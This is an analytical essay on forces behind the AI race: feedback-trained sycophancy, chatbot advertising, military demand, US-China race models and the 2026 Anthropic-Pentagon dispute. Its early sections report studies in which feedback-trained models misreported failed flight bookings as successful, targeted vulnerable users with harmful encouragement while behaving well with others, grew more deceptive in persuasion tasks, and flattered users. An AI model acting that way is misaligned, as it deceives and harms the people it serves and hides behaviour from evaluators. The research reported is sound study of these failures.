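*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already shown in simulations that training on user feedback could cause worse behavior than this. The researchers had a small model, which Meta had trained to be safe, talk to simulated users who gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They then trained the model on these ratings and repeated the process several times. The model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When a flight-booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded.

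In another test, the model learned to recognise simulated users who rewarded harmful encouragement, even when they made up just 2% of the total. It gave them that encouragement and behaved properly with everyone else. An A/B test that averages over all users could easily miss this, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples made little difference, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. It stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to talk people out of booking at all.

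These users were artificial, and the researchers wrote their profiles to make the vulnerable ones recognisable, though the result held when the profiles didn't call those users gullible. The models were also small and dated from 2024. The study shows that such targeting can arise without anyone asking for it, but not how often it happens in real products.

Companies also use AI to win over other people's customers. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions and 20 simulated people chose the one they preferred. The model then trained on the winning version and, in the variant shown here, on the audience's reasons. El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 new cases per task and used another AI model to look for deception:

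| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained version | Deceptive messages before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The abstract's figure of 188.6% more disinformation on social media refers to Qwen, whose share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama became less deceptive on the same task while still winning more votes, so approval and honesty do not always conflict. In sales, Qwen misrepresented products more often but gained almost nothing.

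The simulated audience seems to have been realistic in at least one task. El and Zou showed real people pairs of sales pitches, and these people chose the trained Llama model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, compared with 55.9% for the simulated audience.

El and Zou describe the problem as one of market competition, but they never varied the number of competitors. During training, each model's drafts competed only against each other. A monopolist that trained its model on the same votes would get the same result. Rivals could still matter by making a company more willing to train this way, but the experiment did not test that.

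### Whether people prefer to hear that they are right

The best evidence on real users comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On average, the models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did. Of these prompts, 2,000 were posts from a Reddit forum about conflicts in which other readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51% of these cases. In one case recounted by The Decoder, GPT-4o told someone who had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins that their intention to clean up was "commendable".

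Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. After eight rounds, those who talked to the affirming model felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They were also 13% more likely to say they would use the model again. Across the experiments, people rated affirming answers 9% to 15% higher in quality.

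This fits the reward example closely, because the answers that users rated higher also left them worse at judging their own conduct. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the feature that causes harm also drives engagement, and that developers have little incentive to remove it. If only one company made its chatbot more candid, it might lose users to its competitors.

But participants only said they would return, which is weaker evidence than returning, and those who took bad advice might trust the chatbot less a month later. The study also had no neutral model for comparison, so participants may have disliked criticism more than they liked flattery. The models tested are old by late-2026 standards.

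Kindness and flattery can also look alike. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) found that answers which score high on social sycophancy also score high on receptiveness, a way of engaging with opposing views that makes disagreements go better. Tests that count validation and positive language may therefore penalise good conversation. This objection applies less to Cheng and colleagues, who measured whether a model approved of an action. They also varied the warmth of the answers in one experiment, which made no significant difference to how far participants thought they were in the right.

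People who are already unwell face the greatest risk. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) describes reports of conversations in which frightened users voiced beliefs increasingly detached from reality and the assistant kept affirming them. The paper attributes this to training that rewards short-term approval, under which comforting someone and endorsing their beliefs can earn the same rating.

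### Advertising in chatbots

A flat monthly subscription gives a company a reason to keep customers satisfied, but not to keep them talking, because each further conversation uses computing power and brings in no extra revenue. A company that sells advertising can show more ads in a longer conversation.

ChatGPT's advertising system also depends on the conversation, so it has more information to use when a user reveals more. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that the system uses a language model to work out what a user wants over several exchanges and then runs an auction among advertisers.

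Sam Altman once called advertising a "last resort", according to The Business Index's *Sam Altman Called Ads A Last Resort Now They're Worth $1 Billion* (2026). OpenAI launched ads in February 2026, and by the end of August they were generating revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) says ads help keep a free version available to more than a billion weekly users. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that OpenAI also wants ads to help cover the cost of its AI. Altman seems to have changed his position because OpenAI needed money, but the change doesn't show whether that need came from rivals or from OpenAI's own ambitions.

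ChatGPT's advertising revenue reached an annualized rate of $3 billion just after the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). A rate based on the busiest shopping days probably overstates revenue for a normal year. We also can't tell from sales figures whether advertising has changed how ChatGPT answers.

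### Does engagement make models more capable?

Engagement could speed up AI development by funding it. A user adds to the research budget if they bring in more than they cost to serve. ChatGPT's ads earn $3 billion a year, or less than $3 for each of its more than one billion weekly users. The roughly 250 Anthropic customers who each spent over $10 million in a year brought in a similar amount, at least $2.5 billion.

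Engagement also brings in money from sources other than ads. People who use a chatbot every day are more likely to pay for a subscription, and a large audience helps a company raise money from investors who expect it to become profitable later. Engagement can therefore fund research well before the company makes a profit.

Users also supply data. Nie and colleagues found that training on conversations with their latest model increased engagement depth by 10.6% compared with training on conversations with older ones. But for mathematics and programming, as they point out, developers can check answers automatically, so they depend less on users' opinions of the answers.

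Some features that users want require new abilities. A chatbot that remembers its user needs some of the same technology as an AI agent that works on a project for weeks. Meta's characters became more popular when they could generate pictures, and again when the model could send them unprompted. Other features depend less on capability. Voice conversations need fast replies, which favour smaller models, and companies can change an existing model's personality by fine-tuning it.

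Serving users also takes computing power away from research, since a chip being used to answer questions cannot train a new model at the same time. It also encourages companies to give users less capable models. Meta developed a version of its chat model with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but gave users one with 70 billion because it was cheaper to run.

Pleasing people and being capable can even pull in opposite directions. The seventh version of Meta's chat model was the last before the public launch. Nie and colleagues compared it with Llama 3.1 70B, the general model from which they had made it:

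| Test | General model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 83.6% | 79.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 46.7% | 39.3% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 68.0% | 50.5% |
| Short programming tasks (MBPP) | 86.0% | 66.6% |

The chat model did worse on mathematics and short programming tasks than a general model from Meta about a ninth of its size. GPT-4o scored 76.6% on the mathematics test, yet in side-by-side conversations people preferred the chat model to GPT-4o 46% of the time. People evidently cared little about the abilities those tests measure for this kind of chat.

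Meta was not trying to build a model that was good at math, and a company could put more effort into preserving those skills. Training for conversation also improved one useful ability, following a character's instructions. The model broke them in 26.6% of test replies at first and in 5.8% six versions later. So increasing engagement doesn't have to make a model less capable, but a company can increase it a great deal without improving the underlying model.

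### Consumer companies and business companies

If engagement were an important cause of racing, companies that depend on consumers and advertising should race harder than those that depend on business customers. Meta and Google earn most of their money from advertising. OpenAI earns money from consumer subscriptions, ads and sales to businesses, while Anthropic sells mainly to businesses.

Of the four companies, Anthropic depends least on engagement, but nothing in its huge commitments to buy computing power suggests that it races less. Nobody has measured how hard each company races, and four are too few for a statistical test. Still, one company that races without depending on engagement is enough to show that racing doesn't require it.

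Designing for engagement doesn't by itself make a company race to build the most capable models. Character.AI and Replika, which offer AI companions, have attracted millions of users without becoming frontier developers. A company can satisfy people who want companionship or entertainment with a model well behind the best, so it gains little from being first to a more capable one. A business that wants software written has more reason to switch to a better model. Revenue from businesses may therefore give developers a stronger incentive to improve capabilities than revenue from consumers does.

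AI developers that sell to businesses are still tempted to make models that please users. A business would pay to avoid errors like the false flight bookings that Williams and colleagues observed, but their model made these errors because users could not see that the tool had failed. Approval is a good guide to quality when customers can check the work, as they can with much software, but it is a worse guide for a long report or a legal opinion, which is harder to check.

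One serious weakness of the comparison is that these companies are all in the same race. Anthropic competes with companies that consumers help to fund, and it buys computing power from Google, whose advertising business helps to pay for the data centres. If engagement speeds up OpenAI or Google, Anthropic has a reason to hurry too, even if it never shows an ad. Comparing the companies can show whether a developer needs engaged users of its own to race, but not how fast the industry would move without engaged users.

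## Military demand and rivalry between states

Governments buy AI for their armed forces, compete with each other for the lead in it, and can punish a company that refuses their terms. These are all forms of military pressure, but a developer has to do different things to satisfy them. A general who wants to use an existing model for more purposes needs fewer limits on it, while a president who wants to stay ahead of China needs a more capable model.

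### How much armed forces spend

In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Google, OpenAI and xAI received awards with the same ceiling. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year to Anthropic, roughly 2% of its revenue at the time. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was earning $200 million in a little over a day.

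The Pentagon spends far more than this on AI in general, but most of the money goes elsewhere. For fiscal 2026, which ended in September, it requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, mainly drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Anthropic alone took in more than that between July and September. Even five times the $13.4 billion would be less than a tenth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026.

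These figures understate military demand because they leave out secret programmes and some sales through contractors. But they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for armed forces to be a main source of money for frontier AI.

Military buyers also tend to want changes to existing models. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national security work, and Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports early deployments of other frontier models tuned for military use. Tuning mostly affects which requests a model will carry out and how well it fits the customer's work. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic solved the problem without a more capable model,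 by arranging for the agency to use the model in a way that suited its mission.

For a small company, a military contract can matter much more. Stone (2026) reports in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals and wealthy investors began calling small defence AI firms after the Pentagon expelled Anthropic in 2026. Such contracts and investments can build an industry that applies AI to war without advancing frontier AI much.

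### Google and Project Maven

The best-known refusal before 2026 was also about how AI would be used. In 2017, the Pentagon started Project Maven to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google supplied some of the technology. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter in 2018 demanding that the company leave the project. Google let the contract lapse and published principles in which it pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

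Google dropped the pledge in February 2025. In a post explaining the new principles, Demis Hassabis and a colleague cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. Google's revenue had never depended on weapons, so the size of the military market does not explain the change well. Rivalry between states gave the company a reason to do work that its employees had once persuaded it to give up, and may also have given it a respectable justification for something it already wanted to do.

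Google's departure kept it out of Maven for some years, but other companies did the work. Palantir, a data company that works closely with the US military, now runs the Maven Smart System, which until 2026 used Claude to sort and analyse information.

### When states accelerate

A state may want faster AI development even if its army buys nothing, because it fears what a rival will do with a lead. This problem, known as the security dilemma, is worst when a state cannot tell a rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones, and with AI it often cannot. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would deploy a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity, and news reports said the US National Security Agency had begun using it. A model that finds software flaws for owners to repair can also find them for attackers to exploit. Even if an American official sincerely describes such a model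 as defensive, a Chinese official would still be prudent to prepare for its use in an attack.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, models the choice facing two such states. Each can develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by giving less priority to reducing risk. One state will develop AGI first and receive a payoff of *A*, while the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower state comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, representing dangers such as loss of control, new weapons or war.

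Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline. By accelerating, a state raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, an increase of 0.5 − *x*. Coming first is worth *A* − *B* more than coming second. The state therefore gains by accelerating if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

If the rival accelerates, both states bear the cost *c* whatever the first state does. Accelerating then brings the same gain at no extra cost, so it is always the better reply. The table gives one state's expected payoff when *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3:

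| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared cost of 10: keep to baseline** | 60 | 34 |
| **Shared cost of 10: accelerate** | 66 | 50 |
| **Shared cost of 30: keep to baseline** | 60 | 14 |
| **Shared cost of 30: accelerate** | 46 | 30 |

If the danger is set at 10 points, the state does better by accelerating no matter what its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 30 points, it does best to copy its rival, as in the assurance game. The game changes from one to the other at 16 points, a fifth of the 80 points that separate first place from second. Mutual restraint can therefore be stable even when the prize is much larger than the danger, provided that accelerating would only modestly improve a state's odds of finishing first.

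Abraham and colleagues assume that both states see the same risks and rewards, and they leave differing perceptions to later work. These differences matter because one government's belief in an enormous prize is enough to make both race. Suppose the cost is 10 and the United States uses the numbers above, while China thinks second place is worth 80. China would then gain only 4 by accelerating alone, and would prefer to hold back if it could trust the United States to do the same. But the United States accelerates regardless, so China's best reply is to accelerate too.

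The belief can be about losing as well as winning. The model requires *B* to be positive, so even the loser gets something from AGI. Someone who expects the loser to live under permanent foreign domination might instead put *B* at −100. The gap between first and second place would then be 200 points, and accelerating would be worthwhile even with a shared harm of 30.

### Why a distant finish line helps

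In a second version of the model, the states choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and meanwhile earn something from the AI they already have. In one example, each state earns 3 per round if both keep to the baseline and 2 if both accelerate, a state accelerating alone earns 5, and the shared cost is again 10. If the states had to fix their pace permanently at the start, both would accelerate. If each can respond to a breach by accelerating for good, they can keep to the baseline as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any given round is below about 59%. Above that, the punishment would probably come too late to deter a breach.

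This gives military demand a second way to affect the race. If an army can use each advance immediately, its state gains more by accelerating alone. If the lone accelerator earned 15 per round instead of 5, the states could sustain restraint only while the chance of AGI in a given round was below about 22%. Military buyers could make an agreement between states more fragile even though they pay little of the cost of developing AI.

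Retaliation also requires each state to know what the other is doing. Abraham and colleagues conclude that shared fear of catastrophe would not be enough to make the United States and China cooperate unless they could verify each other's conduct. Their model treats each country as a single decision-maker that directs its companies. This describes neither country well, especially not the United States, where companies were racing each other before the government took much interest.

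### The case for racing China

American politicians and executives cite the rivalry with China to argue for faster AI development and few rules. President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Of the three kinds of pressure, this one most clearly pushes developers to build more capable systems.

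In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most developed argument for keeping the United States well ahead in AI. He wrote that superintelligence could give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps even a way to neutralise an enemy's nuclear weapons, and could make a dictatorship permanent. A large lead, he argued, would let the United States use some of that time to work on safety during the most dangerous period, and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

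If China is going to build superintelligence anyway and would be less careful than the United States, a large American lead could make everyone safer. On this argument, the danger of AI is a reason to move faster. The argument also fits the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a bigger lead lets the leader take more care.

The argument fails if the leader doesn't use the lead to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has announced that it seeks global dominance in AI while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. They also doubt that China would wait without responding. Aschenbrenner's plan needs China either to accept an American safety regime or to lose a confrontation without inflicting losses the United States couldn't bear. An American monopoly might also help a dictator in the United States.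 If spies can steal the technology, the lead may not last long enough to be useful.

A government can also want to win too badly to stop racing. During the Cold War, some Americans said they would rather be dead than red. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who think this way about AI might accept a more than 10% chance of losing control. In the 2013 model, this attitude corresponds to near-maximum enmity. A government that thinks this way would have little reason to use its lead to be more cautious.

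### The case against

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race has three dangers: the United States might lose, the race might start a war, and people might lose control of AI altogether. The first is easy to overlook, but a country that turns a loose competition into an all-out race also makes its rival try harder.

War could start in several ways. Faster military AI leaves less time for decisions in a crisis and might tempt a weaker state to automate the launch of its nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, which could help to order a retaliatory strike if its leaders were dead, is a precedent. Because AI capabilities are hard to compare, both sides might enter a conflict expecting to win. A state that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. Much of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which is already a likely place for a war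 between the two powers to start.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to prevent superintelligence, because both have nuclear weapons, superintelligence is still hypothetical, and politicians may dismiss it as science fiction. But they think the danger of war would rise sharply if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces. If Fearon is right, coming second would be less terrible than Aschenbrenner feared, which weakens the reason to race.

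A race would increase the third danger, which companies themselves acknowledge, partly by making it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety. Rendall and colleagues propose that countries share methods for controlling AI even if they agree on nothing else, since no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. The United States similarly shared information with the Soviet Union during the Cold War about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing these methods would make AI development safer at any given speed, but it would not slow anyone down, and the racing companies in Gan's model responded to more safety research by going faster.

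The disagreement depends mostly on what China would do if the United States slowed down. If China would race regardless, the United States would give up its lead by slowing down and may not make the world much safer. If China would not, racing would create the very threat used to justify it. Rendall and colleagues show that there is little evidence of a determined Chinese race. That is a good reason not to start one, but we cannot infer from it how China would respond to an opportunity to take the lead.

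### What China appears to want

China's stated priority is to spread AI through its economy. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for using AI in industry, science and public services. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States may be more focused on developing frontier models and China on adopting them widely. Rendall and colleagues see no public sign of a Chinese race to superintelligence, and they add that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race have not yet appeared.

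But a secret programme would look the same from outside for some time. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek say openly that they aim for AGI. American companies also adopted that goal long before their government did, so a government's lack of interest may not last.

China's army has its own reasons to want AI. A 2019 government white paper on defence described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and Chinese military writers discuss faster command decisions and uncrewed weapons. Specialised systems could provide much of this. An army can modernise by buying drones that recognise targets without trying to build a machine that surpasses people at everything. American observers who treat every Chinese military AI project as part of a race to superintelligence confuse two programmes that need different technology.

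The United States has not always acted like a country in an all-out race. It has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, and now allows Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed the first state to reach superintelligence would rule the world would be unlikely to let its rival buy the hardware. Some of the talk about China must therefore serve other purposes, including opposing regulation at home.

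### Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon dispute of 2026 is the clearest case of a government trying to change what a frontier developer would allow. Most of this account of the negotiations comes from the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which relied on undisputed facts.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Anthropic's rules for military users were already looser than its commercial ones and permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The two prohibited uses were mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see or block the military's requests to Claude.

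In the autumn of 2025, during talks about a wider deployment of Claude, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably enough, given the harm a mistake would do. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A promise to stay within the law would therefore not cover the uses that worried it most.

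On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit "any lawful use". Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also said many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to agree.

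Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused to supply Claude without the limits, the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk and stop its own partners from working with it. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to comply. The threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable. But both make sense as ways to get Anthropic to remove the limits, rather than to build a better model.

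### The refusal and the punishment

Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies that needed time to replace it, such as the Pentagon, up to six months. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

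Read literally, this went far beyond the loss of a contract. If Google, which also works for the Pentagon, had obeyed, Anthropic would have lost one of its suppliers of computing power. A government that buys very little from a company can still threaten the company's existence by threatening its suppliers and customers.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The law behind it is meant to stop an adversary from sabotaging military systems. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote in a supporting memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also wrote that the risk had increased when the company insisted on its terms and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The morning after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on their draft contract.

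The government also had a more serious concern, that a commander might have to wait for a supplier's approval in the middle of a battle. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the military could call the company for permission if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, makes the general argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the military faces real uncertainty when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

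This is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. It is a much weaker reason to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic, because their use of Claude gave Anthropic no say over military operations.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Sam Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. These terms sounded very similar to the limits Anthropic had just been punished for keeping. OpenAI also said it would run the models on its own cloud, keep control of its safety systems and involve staff with security clearances.

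But OpenAI had accepted use for all lawful purposes. Its published wording barred its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. In a memo to employees that later leaked, Amodei called the promised safety layer "safety theater". Within days, after wider criticism, OpenAI added wording that ruled out intentional surveillance of Americans.

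If OpenAI's limits are binding, the Pentagon gave one company roughly what it had refused another, and the dispute was more about who decides, or about dislike of Anthropic, than about the uses themselves. If the limits are not binding, OpenAI supplied what Anthropic had withheld. In either case, the Pentagon could punish Anthropic because it expected a competitor to be available, as Hegseth had said at the February meeting.

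Some consumers quickly rewarded Anthropic for its refusal, though they had little to gain from it personally. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store that weekend, and the analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans removed the ChatGPT app about four times as often on 28 February as the day before. The backlash did no obvious lasting damage to OpenAI, and ChatGPT still had a huge audience later in the year.

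### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws to designate it a supply-chain risk, according to its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington (Anthropic, 2026). A judge in California blocked the first designation on 26 March while the case continued. On 8 April, the Washington court declined to suspend the second, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

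In court, the government retreated from Hegseth's announcement. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the government conceded that military contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and that the designation under the first law did not even stop them from using Claude to write military software.

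The California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The evidence contradicted the sabotage theory, because Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot inspect. Lin noted that officials had called the company a threat while discussing with it how to use Mythos. The Pentagon remained free to choose its suppliers.

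Michael reaffirmed the Pentagon's label in early September (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*). On 25 September the Washington court upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

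Katsas's concern is about how Anthropic might build a model, so the company's inability to alter one after delivery does not fully answer it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, Katsas stressed that such models are unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". But every frontier developer sells a black box and could shape its design. Anthropic differed because it refused to give up its limits. If unpredictability plus a refusal is enough to make a supplier a security risk, the government can apply the label to any AI company that insists on limits.

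Anthropic made a similar point on 13 October, when it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

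### What the refusal cost and what it changed

Anthropic lost its military business and much of its other federal work, and spent most of the year in court. Its revenue still more than doubled in the quarter after the designation, though it might have grown faster without the dispute. The California court's early intervention protected the company from the worst of Hegseth's order. A company with fewer commercial customers, or one that had to wait longer for a court to act, might have had to give in.

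The Pentagon found Claude harder to replace than Hegseth had implied. It had planned to remove Anthropic's products by the end of August but kept using them until early October because Claude was part of so many systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report that draws on the BBC. Meanwhile, the Pentagon expanded its work with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*), but he had a clear interest in saying this because his company sells to the Pentagon and runs one of the affected systems. Still, the military had new suppliers within about seven months.

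Nobody outside the government knows whether those suppliers' models now do the two things Anthropic refused to allow. The refusal may have delayed such uses, or it may only have changed whose model the military would use. It did not slow the development of AI, since Anthropic and its rivals kept training more capable models throughout the dispute. The refusal is also weak evidence about whether a developer could afford to slow down, because a company that stops improving its product risks losing all its customers, not just the sales it gives up by declining certain uses.

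It may even have strengthened the case inside the company for moving quickly. In April, seven weeks after the president had banned Anthropic's products, senior White House officials were talking to Amodei about working together on Mythos. They wanted access to a model that could find dangerous flaws in software. A developer could conclude that it can defend its limits only while its models are so capable that the government wants them anyway, which gives even a company that cares mainly about those limits a reason to stay ahead.

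## Whether the shares of structure and intention can be measured

In February 2026, the same people at Anthropic made two decisions two days apart. They withdrew the company's promise to pause, by their own account because of pressure from rivals, and they refused the Pentagon's terms even though the government could threaten their suppliers. Even when we know exactly how the causes work, there is often no single answer to what percentage of the race comes from the situation and what percentage from the people in it. Some narrower questions do have a single answer.

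### Incentives and selection

In an incentive explanation, the situation changes what a given person or company chooses, as when a company releases a model early because a rival is about to release one. The race models in earlier sections are all of this kind. A selection explanation is about how the situation affects who is left to choose. If cautious companies lose money and staff, hasty ones will end up making most of the decisions, even if nobody changes their mind.

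The classic statement of the second idea is *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950), which argued that economists need not assume that firms know how to maximise their profits. Profitable firms survive and loss-making firms disappear, whatever their reasons for acting. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road had petrol stations. Soon everyone still moving would be on that road. If the stations were moved to another road, the traffic would move too, although no traveller had changed course.

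In his business example, wages rise and every employer truthfully tells a survey that they have not adjusted their workforce. Firms that already used less labour for each machine now have lower costs than the others and are more likely to survive, so the average firm ends up using less labour, but the survey would not show why. Competition could likewise cause the haste in AI even if every executive truthfully said that rivals had never influenced them.

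Suppose five cautious and five hasty developers start with equal computing power. If the cautious ones double theirs every year and the hasty ones triple theirs, the hasty five will own about 84% of the total after four years, even though no developer has become hastier.

The two explanations predict different things if a developer's rivals go away. A developer that hurries because of an incentive would slow down, while one that leads the industry because it was always in a hurry would keep hurrying. Both explanations imply that the market would not weed out slow developers if every developer slowed down together, because in Alchian's account a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors.

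Anthropic's withdrawn promise fits the incentive explanation better than the selection one. The founders changed the commitment themselves while the company was growing fast, and a less scrupulous company had not taken its place. The Pentagon dispute looks more like selection, since Anthropic kept its limits and the military moved its work to other suppliers. Selection also happens among staff. When a researcher resigns because the work is too dangerous, the people who remain are a little less worried on average, and others who share that view may never have applied.

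However, selection needs variety and time, and there have been only a few frontier developers, and only for a few years. A firm that survives by luck can also appear to have survived on merit. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, with the leaders ahead only by luck. We would therefore need to know how many cautious AI companies started out and why they failed before concluding that caution eliminated them.

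Another complication is that Alchian's firms survive on profits they have earned, whereas an AI company can lose money for years if investors expect it to make money later. Investors' beliefs are then part of the environment that determines which companies last. Alchian also observed that firms unsure of what works tend to copy those that have succeeded. If developers buy enormous amounts of computing power because the leader did, they are responding both to their situation and to a belief about why the leader succeeded, which may be wrong.

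### When psychology can be left out

In *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994), the philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn asked when we can explain conduct without knowing what people think. They examined the theory that people choose the best means to their ends, which most philosophers take as a claim about psychology. As Protevi (2016) explains in *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*, they argue that the theory often succeeds instead because the investigator works out people's interests from their position and predicts that they will behave as if they were pursuing those interests. If so, the pattern of behavior will remain when different people hold the same positions.

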